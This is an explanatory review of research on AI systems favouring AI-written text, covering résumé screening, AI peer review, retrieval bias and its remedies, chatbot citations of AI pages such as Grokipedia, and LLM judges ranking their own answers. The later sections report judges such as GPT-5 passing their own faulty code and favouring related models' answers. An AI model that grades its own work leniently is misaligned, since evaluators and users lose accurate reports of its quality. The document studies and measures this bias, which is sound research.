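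To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained a human and an AI summary for each of five candidates, and a model chose four of the ten summaries. Candidates with the judge's own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. The simulation used the newly written summaries, so their extra facts could also have affected these results. It also made every applicant compete against an AI rewrite of their own résumé, which doesn't happen in a real pool. The figures therefore suggest that the bias could affect shortlists, but they are weaker evidence of how many people it would exclude.

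Models that screen resumes can change their decisions when a resume's presentation changes but the candidate's qualifications do not. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, built 102 fictional candidates of known ability and used software to reject any rewrite that changed their qualifications. Across six small open models, changing the presentation altered between 29% and 46% of decisions about which of two candidates was better. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs but still changed 30% of its decisions when the presentation changed.

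With Qwen2.5 7B, AI polish altered 40% of decisions, while the kind of jumbled layout produced by extracting text from a file altered 47%. These results suggest that some of the apparent preference for AI prose could be a more general sensitivity to presentation. They don't show that polish helps an applicant, because both candidates in a pair received the same treatment.

### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

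The same problem arises in scientific review, where more is at stake in each text. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 papers people had submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had an AI system write a new paper from each one's keywords. In a revised version of the study, three 2026 models scored both sets from 1 to 10, and a paper needed an average of 6 to be accepted.

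| Reviewer | Average score, human / AI papers | Accepted, human / AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 47% / 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 49% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 47% / 71% |

The differences in score are small, but many papers lie close to the threshold, so acceptance rates differ much more.

The two papers in each pair cover the same topic but differ in content. Running real experiments would have cost too much, so the AI system predicted its results, and the researchers capped its claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. The reviewers compared real findings with invented ones they couldn't check.

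Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science read 15 of the pairs without knowing who wrote them. Of their 30 judgements, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the AI paper and three favoured neither. However, Li and colleagues chose the 15 pairs in which the AI paper's lead was largest. The AI reviewer is most likely to have erred in the AI paper's favour in those pairs, so the result can't be generalised to all 100 pairs.

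In another test, closer to the paired design, they had a model reword human papers while keeping the results and other content. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That rise is within the range of the gaps between human and AI papers, so wording might account for much of those gaps. *Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that a paper's language can change an AI review when the research stays the same. In both studies, the reworded papers may have been easier to read.

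Tone may also affect scores. Papers about bias, security attacks or model failures scored 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers on new methods that human reviewers had rated equally. AI-written abstracts stayed positive even on these topics, which may have kept their scores from falling.

A reviewer who is lenient towards all papers can also seem to favour AI-written ones. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviews written entirely by language models gave higher scores than human reviews to papers of every quality, and their scores barely rose as the papers improved. Scoring like this inflates the marks of weak papers most. If AI-written papers were weaker on average, the reviewer would seem to favour them without responding to their authorship. Such leniency can't explain the gap that Li and colleagues found, because the same reviewers scored the human papers lower.

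### Generated text against retrieved documents

Research seems to conflict on whether models favour AI-written text when they answer questions from documents, where they have to find out what is true rather than judge merit. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave models a question with two passages, one from a search and one by a language model. When the passages disagreed, the models tended to follow the generated one, even when it was wrong. *LLMs Are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that models preferred their own text when the prompt concerned style. When the prompt asked for facts, the preference disappeared and the answer depended on the passage's accuracy.

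In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) retrieved five Wikipedia pages for each of 2,391 questions, making sure that at least one page contained the answer. Four models then answered from the original pages or from one of 13 altered versions. Language models wrote some of these versions as summaries, paraphrases or lists of facts. Simpler software made the others by cutting the pages down to selected words or sentences.

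For each version, the researchers measured answer retention, meaning whether a page known to contain the answer still supported it after the change. Retention was the main influence on accuracy. When it was high, wording, structure and length had little effect. After accounting for retention, the models did no better with AI-written versions than with the others. An earlier study that credited a rewriting method with better answers may therefore have measured how many answers the method preserved.

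The experiments disagree mainly because they differ in whether authorship was tied to the answer. If a model's own answer is to take the antibiotic with a meal, a passage it writes will probably recommend the same. If the model then picks this passage over the journal article, it could be favouring its own style or its own answer. In the study by Ross and colleagues, an AI paraphrase of the article would still recommend an empty stomach, so the model could use the paraphrase without giving up the article's answer.

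Żatuchin's analysis of the results from Tan and colleagues fits this account. The average score for following generated text was 0.60 when a model read its own passage and 0.45 when it read another model's. Among passages from other models, the average was 0.56 for those from the same family and 0.39 for those from other families. Related models probably share beliefs as well as style, so these figures can't separate the effects of the two.

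Generated passages had a further advantage. Tan and colleagues found that models respond to how closely a passage matches the question and whether it is complete. A passage written to answer a question is usually both relevant and complete, while a search may return a fragment on a broader subject.

Ross and colleagues found that AI wording does little to help or harm a model's use of the same information. But each model saw all five pages in the same form, so the study didn't test whether a model would believe an AI-written page over a human-written one that contradicted it. The search results were also fixed, so the study couldn't detect any preference for AI text in the search itself.

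An experiment could test whether a model favours AI writing. For each question, a person and an AI system would each write one passage for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The model would see the human passage for one answer alongside the AI passage for the other, and then the reverse. A model that favoured AI writing would choose the AI passage's answer both times, while one that favoured its own belief would give the same answer both times.

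## Checking what search systems rank and chatbots cite

In the tests on retrieved documents, every model read the same fixed pages, but a deployed chatbot reads whatever its search system ranks highest. If that system ranks AI-written pages above comparable human-written ones, the chatbot's answers will rely on them more, even if the chatbot itself gives both kinds equal weight. Several well-known search models do rank AI-written text modestly higher, mostly because of how developers train them. Chatbots also cite a fair number of AI-written pages, but the published counts don't show whether that number is too high.

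### How a neural retriever scores a passage

A neural retriever is a language model that turns text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It converts the passages in a collection ahead of time. When a query arrives, it converts that too, and scores each passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ

The passages with the highest scores go to the chatbot.

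Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, one for how well a passage fits the topic and one for how polished the writing is. A query about the antibiotic is (1, 0.2), the journal passage is (0.9, 0.1) and a chatbot-written page is (0.8, 0.8). The journal passage scores 0.92 and the chatbot page 0.96, so the chatbot page ranks first although it fits the topic less well. The numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings, but a retriever can still learn to rank polished writing higher.

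To test for this, researchers have a language model rewrite each passage in a human-written collection, keeping the meaning the same. They then search both versions together and check whether humans or the model wrote the top results. Early studies compared the two groups with standard measures of search quality, which count only passages that somebody has judged relevant. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how that can mislead. In its example, human passages fill six of the top ten places, including the first two, but the AI passages get the better score (0.93 against 0.68) because nobody had judged the top two.

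They proposed counting authorship alone, with more weight for higher places. Place i has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), so the first five places have weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5, 0.431 and 0.387, which add up to 2.949. The measure is the human share of this weight minus the AI share:

ΔNDSR@5 = (weight of human passages − weight of AI passages) / 2.949

The score runs from −1, when AI wrote all five passages, to +1, when people did. For example, if the top five are human, AI, AI, human, AI, the human passages have a total weight of 1.431 and the AI passages 1.518, which gives a score of about −0.03. The score is close to zero, even though AI wrote three of the five, because the human passage in first place has the most weight. If the first two passages trade places, the score drops to −0.28.

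### The case for low perplexity

In 2024, Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tend to rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a tendency they called source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. On a collection of scientific claims, a retriever called ANCE ranked a relevant AI-written passage first for 24.7% of queries and a relevant human-written passage first for 15.3%.

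Dai and colleagues suspected that retrievers favour AI text because both come from similar language models, and they had also noticed that the AI versions had lower perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued that low perplexity was the cause. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, and ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections tested, although human checkers found little difference in quality between the rewrites.

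Rewriting at another temperature can still change a passage's meaning slightly, so Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of perplexity from the difference between human and AI versions. With only two kinds of author, their method amounts to:

effect of perplexity = (average AI score − average human score) / (average AI perplexity − average human perplexity)

Across six retrievers and three collections, the estimated effect of perplexity on scores was negative in 16 of 18 cases, meaning lower perplexity went with higher scores, and statistically significant in 10. But the method assumes that AI authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If the AI versions also use more specific words, any advantage from those words counts as an effect of perplexity.

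Xion and Nejdl looked at individual pairs of passages instead of averages. They measured perplexity with each retriever's own encoder, then checked how often the more predictable passage in a pair also got the higher relevance score. For every model, the rate was close to the 50% expected from guessing or below it. For the retriever Contriever, it was only 42.2% on the scientific claims.

These results are compatible because average perplexity and average score can move together across whole collections even if perplexity barely helps predict which of two passages a retriever will score higher. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score over about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. Low perplexity therefore looks like one sign of a style that retrievers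 score highly, which leaves the question of where they learn to do so.

### What relevance labels teach a retriever

Many retrievers learn from relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer a given query. These labels usually come from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. Other retrievers learn without them, for example by treating neighbouring passages from the same document as related.

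Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, and the preference was statistically significant in 61. Their average scores were between −0.10 and −0.12, so AI passages had about 55% of the weighted places in the top five and human passages 45%. The other eight retrievers showed no common pattern. For example, SimCSE favoured human text in 13 collections, while GTE favoured AI text in 13.

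Retrievers differ in many ways besides their training data, so the researchers also took three trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | Score on MS MARCO, before → after | Collections where it favoured AI text, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.280 → +0.012 | 7 → 12 of 14 |
| E5 | +0.094 → −0.044 | 8 → 13 of 14 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 → −0.053 | 1 → 13 of 14 |

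Contriever still slightly favoured human text on MS MARCO itself, but the training had removed nearly all of that preference. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from more than one page, the training instead reduced a strong preference for AI passages (−0.273) to almost none (−0.004). Relevance training seems to replace varied preferences with a similar, mild preference for AI text.

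The AI passages in these collections were mostly shorter than the human ones, and retrievers often favour short passages. When Huang and colleagues made the AI versions longer than the human ones, the label-trained retrievers' preference for AI text weakened but mostly remained.

### The shortcut

During training, a retriever is given a query with one relevant passage, the positive, and several others, the negatives. Training adjusts it to score the positive above the negatives. Ideally it learns to match passages to queries by meaning. But if the positives also tend to be better written, it can learn to score any well-written passage slightly higher, because that also helps separate positives from negatives.

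MS MARCO contains that shortcut. Its positives have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words, meaning words that appear in fewer passages. AI versions differ from human ones in the same two ways. These differences are small on average but consistent. Inside the retrievers, the average vector change from a human passage to its AI version also points in much the same direction as the change from a negative to a positive.

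Huang and colleagues show mathematically why the shortcut pays. With the usual training method, the best possible score for a passage is, apart from a constant for each query:

score = ln [P(content | positive) / P(content | negative)] + ln [P(style | positive, content) / P(style | negative, content)]

All the probabilities are for a given query. The style term is zero only if positives and negatives with the same content are written alike. Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of positives and 40% of negatives are polished. Polish then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to a passage's score, and plain writing subtracts the same amount.

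Favoring polished text can be reasonable when people wrote the whole collection, since someone who writes carefully may also be careful with facts. It becomes less reliable as AI systems write more of the web, because polish in their text is not a sign of care. In these tests, the two passages being compared have the same meaning, so polish can't show which is more accurate.

Xion and Nejdl also found that training shapes the preference. In both of their collections, Contriever favoured human text before it was trained on MS MARCO and AI text afterwards. When they trained it on human-written passages from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries answered from Wikipedia, it strongly favoured human text. When they trained it on AI rewrites of the same passages, it favoured AI text. A developer who trains a search model on synthetic text, which is often cheaper, may therefore give it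 a preference for AI text.

The two studies seem to disagree on Natural Questions. Huang and colleagues tested a retriever trained only on that dataset, and it favoured AI text in all 14 collections, by an average of −0.263. The choice of negative examples may explain the difference. Xion and Nejdl also tested their retrievers on the collection they had trained them on, so familiarity with the human passages could have helped those passages rank higher.

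### Two remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to remove the shortcut from the training data. Developers usually train retrievers with "hard" negatives, which are passages that look relevant to a query but aren't labeled relevant. These tend to be less polished than the passages labeled relevant. Huang and colleagues instead trained a retriever using only passages labeled relevant to other queries as negatives, so that right and wrong passages were about equally well written. The average bias over 14 collections shrank from −0.099 to −0.024.

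Search quality also fell, from 0.493 to 0.475 on NDCG@5, a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant passages fill the top places. Training on hard negatives helps a retriever tell a good answer from a near miss, so leaving them out lowers search quality. When the researchers chose hard negatives from among other queries' positives, the bias stayed low at −0.023, but quality recovered only slightly, to 0.478. These figures are averages, and the bias remained large in some cases. On a collection of COVID-19 research, for example, it was still −0.182 with the first version of the remedy.

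The other remedy leaves the retriever as it is and edits the passage vectors. The researchers averaged the difference between AI and human versions of sample passages to find a direction n, scaled to length 1, and removed that component from each passage vector v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

In the two-number example, this deletes the number for polish, so the journal passage scores 0.90 and ranks above the chatbot page, which scores 0.80. To check that the direction carries over to new material, the researchers estimated it without using the collection they were testing. The average bias fell to 13% of its original size in ANCE, but only to 39–68% in the other four retrievers. In an earlier version of the experiment, which used five collections, average search quality fell by no more than 0.003.

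Wang and colleagues had proposed a similar correction, which estimates how much perplexity affects the score and removes that effect. In a direct comparison on five collections, their correction left about 65% of the bias, while removing the direction left about 51%. One would expect this gap if perplexity is only part of the style that retrievers score higher.

A developer who can retrain a retriever will probably reduce source bias more by changing the negatives used in training. Editing the vectors takes less work and barely affects search quality, so it suits a system already in use. Neither remedy checks whether a passage is true, so a retriever with no source bias can still rank a false page first.

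### Keyword search

Some search systems still match words instead of vectors. The most common method, BM25, gives a passage points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. Earlier studies found that such systems favour human-written text, which would help offset neural retrievers' preference for AI-generated text.

In a 2025 study, Huang and colleagues tested BM25 and three other keyword methods on eight collections. With queries that people had written, all four methods favoured human passages in every collection. When GPT-4 rephrased the queries, BM25's preference for human text fell from 0.346 to 0.194 on MS MARCO and reversed on HotpotQA, from 0.118 to −0.016. This scale also runs from −1 to +1 but covers the first 200 results.

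Keyword methods give higher scores to passages whose words resemble those in the query, so they favour human passages when the query is human-written and AI passages when it is AI-written. For one of the four methods, the researchers proved that the average score has an upper limit, which falls as the mix of words in the passages moves away from the mix in the queries. Across the collections, the difference in similarity correlated closely with the preference (0.93 to 0.96).

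This matters for chatbots because they often write their own search queries. A user might type "antibiotic with food or not", and the chatbot might search for "recommended administration of the antibiotic relative to meals". The second query is more similar to AI prose. A developer can measure the effect by running both queries and comparing whether people or AI wrote the top results.

### How often chatbots cite AI-written pages

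The retrievers in these experiments are open models that anyone can test. The companies behind the main chatbots disclose little about how their search systems rank pages, so outside researchers have to study the citations in the chatbots' answers instead.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real user questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified about 16% of those as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

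ChatGPT's figure is probably too low for a fair comparison. It is the number of AI-written pages divided by all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't extract. If they extracted text from 73% of ChatGPT's pages, the same rate as for the whole sample, its share would be about 10%, similar to Perplexity's. Copilot's share would still be much higher.

The detector also makes mistakes. It correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts in a controlled test, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If all of those articles really were AI-written, and if Pangram misses the same proportion of the AI-written pages that chatbots cite, the true share of cited pages that are AI-written would be nearer 23% than 16%. The controlled test doesn't measure how often Pangram wrongly flags recent human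 writing, because its human texts all predate 2022.

A page that Pangram flags can still be a good source. Some flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's library of biomedical papers, where a flagged paper could report sound research that its authors wrote up with a chatbot's help. Others were on news sites and Reddit. One site with 28 flagged pages describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and says it isn't always accurate. The audit didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate.

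A count of citations also misses answers that cite nothing. About 9% of the answers had no citations, rising to nearly 12% for health questions. In those cases the chatbot may have relied only on what it learned in training, so the user was depending on an AI source that no audit of web pages would detect.

The number of pages a chatbot cites varies greatly between audits. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted about 15 per answer for ChatGPT and seven for Gemini. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reported two for ChatGPT and ten for Gemini, based on 396,188 citations collected between June and September 2026. The studies used different questions at different times, so one study's ranking of chatbots may not hold in the other.

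### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its AI model Grok, in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia. Because its articles are known to be AI-written, researchers can study citations to them without an AI-text detector.

The Guardian tested GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, and found that it cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. These included questions about the pay of Iran's Basij militia and the life of the historian Richard Evans, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. Rahul M (2026) notes in *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* that ChatGPT cited Grokipedia selectively, on obscure or sensitive topics. Fewer good pages exist on such topics, so Grokipedia may have had less competition in the search results. The tests show that ChatGPT could cite Grokipedia,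 but a dozen or so questions chosen by journalists aren't enough to estimate how often it did so in ordinary use.

Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared the two soon after Grokipedia's launch and found that many articles closely followed their Wikipedia versions. A chatbot that finds the same claim in both may therefore not have two independent sources for it. The two encyclopedias differ more in what they cite. Grokipedia cites many more sites that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable or have blacklisted, including the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic work and news reports make up smaller shares of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, and a second comparison, using 200 articles on core topics from September 2026, gave the same result.

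Bill Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked what Grokipedia said about him. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) describes two articles. One merges his life with that of a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002. The other is 5,600 words long and only about him, and he found 32 errors in it. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him has no errors. Both Grokipedia articles had a label saying that Grok had checked the facts. Adair did see some value in the site, because it finds details that Wikipedia lacks.

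One person's biography is a tiny sample, but the subject of an article can spot mistakes that few other readers would notice. Only seven of the 32 errors were completely made up. A chatbot with a search tool could not easily tell from the writing that the rest were errors, and the label would make it more likely to trust them.

Grokipedia also stopped correcting its articles for several months. Readers can suggest edits, which Grok is supposed to review. In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in Lawfare that this process had halted, in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Most suggestions had previously got a decision within minutes, but none had been approved or rejected since about 24 April, and the researchers could find no article that had changed, according to ThePrint. Two automated Grok accounts had made 57.8% of all edit requests, and they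 had stopped even earlier, between March and mid-April. PPC Land's *grokipedia halts edits on april 24 leaving 13 002 suggestions stuck* reports that the article on SpaceX still didn't mention the company's public share offering, launched on 12 June, although several users had suggested adding it. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September.

A source's reliability can therefore change while its name stays the same. In July, a chatbot that had learned to trust Grokipedia because it made corrections quickly would have been reading pages from April. For questions about recent events, it would have needed the date each article was last changed as well as the site's name.

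### From counting citations to measuring a preference

Suppose an audit finds that 15% of a chatbot's citations go to AI-written pages. Whether the chatbot favours such pages depends on what share of its search results they made up. If they made up 10%, the chatbot cited them disproportionately often, whereas at 25% it cited them disproportionately rarely.

Suppose the search returned 1,000 pages over many questions, 100 of them (10%) AI-written, and the chatbot cited 200, 30 of them (15%) AI-written. The chatbot then cited 30% of the AI-written pages it received and 19% of the human-written ones (170 of 900). Comparing cited pages with retrieved pages also reduces the effect of an imperfect detector. If the detector misses the same fraction of AI-written pages in both groups, the 10% and 15% are both too low, but the ratio between them is still right.

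The gap may still be justified if the AI pages were better. Suppose human checkers find that 60 of the 100 AI pages and 340 of the 900 human pages answer their question correctly. AI systems then wrote 60 of the 400 correct pages, or 15%, so a chatbot that chose evenly among correct pages would give AI pages 15% of its citations. If instead 40% of each group were correct, AI systems would have written 10% of the correct pages, and their accuracy would not fully explain a 15% share.

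Relevance, completeness and date can also make a page worth citing, so a careful audit would compare AI and human pages that match on these as well. It would also check whether AI pages make up a larger share of the pages retrieved than of the pages available on the same topics. A larger share would point to the search system, whereas a larger AI share among the pages cited than among those retrieved would point to the chatbot's own selection.

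Developers can record all of these figures, but outsiders usually see only the cited pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos had no record of the other retrieved pages, so their 16% can't be compared with the share among all retrieved pages. To get that record, a researcher can build a small search system with an open model and log every page it retrieves, although the result may not apply to a commercial chatbot.

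Even a complete log of citations doesn't measure how much each source influenced an answer. A chatbot might cite Grokipedia for a date of birth and take everything important from the BBC, or cite a page to disagree with it. To find out how much a page influenced the answer, a researcher has to remove it from the model's input, or replace it with a page that makes the opposite claim, and see whether the answer changes.

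## Measuring how far a model favours its own answers

A model that grades answers or continues a conversation often has its own writing in its input. Researchers have to separate the model's preference from the quality of the text to find out whether it gives its own writing too much weight. Current models favour their own answers when they act as judges, and often those of closely related models too. In conversation the results are mixed. A model changes its answer less often when it can see the earlier one, but in debates most models give more weight to an answer labelled as a peer's than to their own.

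### Why a high win rate proves little

The crudest measure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates for eight models that answered medical questions and then ranked all the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, while Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own above only 18.8%. By this measure, Opus appears extremely biased towards its own answers and Qwen appears biased against its own.

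However, the other seven judges also ranked Opus's answers above about 86% of competing answers, and Qwen's above about 14%. Most of the gap between the two win rates therefore comes from differences in the answers. An unbiased judge that wrote the best answer to every question would have a win rate of 100%. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, make the same objection to earlier studies that simply asked a model to compare its own text with another model's.

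### Holding the answer fixed

A better measure keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. Every judge ranks all the answers to a question, and the researcher compares the ranks that one answer receives:

bias = average rank from the outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the model placed its own answer closer to the top than the others did. Suppose eight models answer the antibiotic question and then rank the eight answers. Seven outside judges rank one answer 3, 4, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 3, an average of 4. Its own model ranks it 3, so the bias is +1. A poor answer that the outside judges rank seventh and its own model ranks sixth also has a bias of +1, although it loses most of its comparisons.

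*Beyond the Surface* (2025) had already used outside "gold" judges as a standard: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Comparing scores can mislead, though, because some judges mark everything severely. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet it ranked those answers above 93.7% of their competitors. Comparing ranks avoids this problem because every judge has the same eight places to fill.

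The outside judges also favour their own answers, which inflates the measured bias. When a judge moves its own answer up by b places, it pushes the other seven down by b/7 on average. If all eight judges do this, the measured bias is b + b/7, or 8b/7. A measured bias of 1.22 would mean that a typical judge lifts its own answer by about 1.07 places.

### Eight models on 620 medical questions

Ansari and colleagues found that all eight models they tested favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places in a ranking of eight. They tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen on 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence. Each model judged the eight answers in random order without names, scored them on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them. The average ranks below follow from the published win rates and biases.

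| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the others | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

The measure has a ceiling that makes strong models hard to compare with the rest. The outside judges already put Opus's answers in second place on average, so Opus could raise them by only one place. It raised them by 0.97, so the ceiling may be hiding a preference as strong as Sol's. Sonnet could have raised its own answers by 3.5 places but raised them by only 0.65, which is better evidence of a mild preference.

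The five criteria didn't cause the bias. It was still +1.26 when the judges ranked the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The bias also didn't depend on the judges knowing which model wrote each answer. On 200 questions, telling them reduced it slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15.

The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations. Each model played the doctor in 200 teaching cases, with another model, Mistral Small, as the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns, and the average bias stayed between +0.53 and +0.62. Win rates can mislead as a measure of this bias. From turn two to turn eight, Qwen3.5-122B's conversations fell from first to last of the eight models and its win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its bias fell much less, from +0.62 to +0.41.

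Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the bias score shows how far a model disagrees with a panel of AI judges, not whether it is wrong. If one model prioritises safety warnings and the other seven value brevity, the first will write longer answers and rank them higher, and doctors might agree with it. Researchers need tasks with known correct verdicts to show that a judge is wrong about its own work.

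### Yes-or-no rubrics

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used such tasks in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. In rubric-based evaluation, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether an output meets a specific criterion. Software can check the verdict on two benchmarks: IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with tests that the code must pass.

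The researchers looked only at criteria that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then compared a judge's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards models from other families:

ratio = share of its own failures that it passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient towards all answers. The table gives the results on LiveCodeBench for six of the 12 judges.

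| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed another model's faulty code. It also wrote the best code of the 12 models, and the mistakes a strong model still makes tend to be subtle. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly capable model had failed, and found a ratio between 5 and 12, depending on the other model. They also grouped outputs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but in the easiest group it passed none of its own failures.

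Difficulty therefore explains part of GPT-5's result. Much of the rest may come from repeated mistakes. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing code may misunderstand it in the same way while checking the code. Its verdict then wrongly favours its own code, but not necessarily because it prefers its own writing.

Results on the other benchmarks were weaker. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two clearly so. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has criteria that software can't check, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. Six judges were clearly more lenient to themselves there, while others, including both Llama models, were stricter. These differences can still affect rankings. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself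 10.9.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges chose between two complete outputs than when they checked criteria or gave a score. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.7 at low reasoning effort and 1.6 at high, with wide margins of error.

### Favouring models of the same family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour related models when none of the answers are their own. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The judges chose between pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders.

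The obvious measure is how much more often a Qwen judge picks Qwen's answers than those of other families. It repeats the mistake of the win rate, as a simple model shows. Let P(j, c) be the average share of wins that judge family j gives to candidate family c:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is the candidate's general strength, and g(j, c) is the extra support it gets from this judge. By definition, the extra support adds up to zero across the four judges for each candidate, and across the four candidates for each judge. Comparing a Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its average support for the other three candidates' answers gives 4/3 × (b + g), which includes Qwen's general strength. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with the other three judges' average support for them gives 4/3 × g, which removes that strength.

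By the obvious measure, Qwen seemed to favour its family's answers by 16 points, and Yi seemed to have no preference. The corrected preference was 7.6 points for both, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Yi's figure rose because Yi judges gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the wins, while the other judges gave the same answers only 42.1%. The judges were also unreliable in that swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of their choices.

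Two people also judged some of the pairs without knowing who wrote them. Adding their verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged. This makes it less likely that a real difference in quality caused the effect, although the two people agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they saw.

In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Combined with the +1.22 for a model's own answers, this roughly implies that a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher than unrelated judges did, and its close relative's about 1.15 places higher. Most of the apparent self-preference on those questions may therefore be a family preference. Ansari and colleagues caution that they would need more models per family to separate the two properly.

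Pombal and colleagues also found a family effect on LiveCodeBench, in 11 of 12 judges. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's faulty code than towards its own, with a ratio of 9.0 for GPT-5's code and 6.0 for its own. Shared blind spots and the subtlety of GPT-5's mistakes could explain that difference, but a preference for its own text can't.

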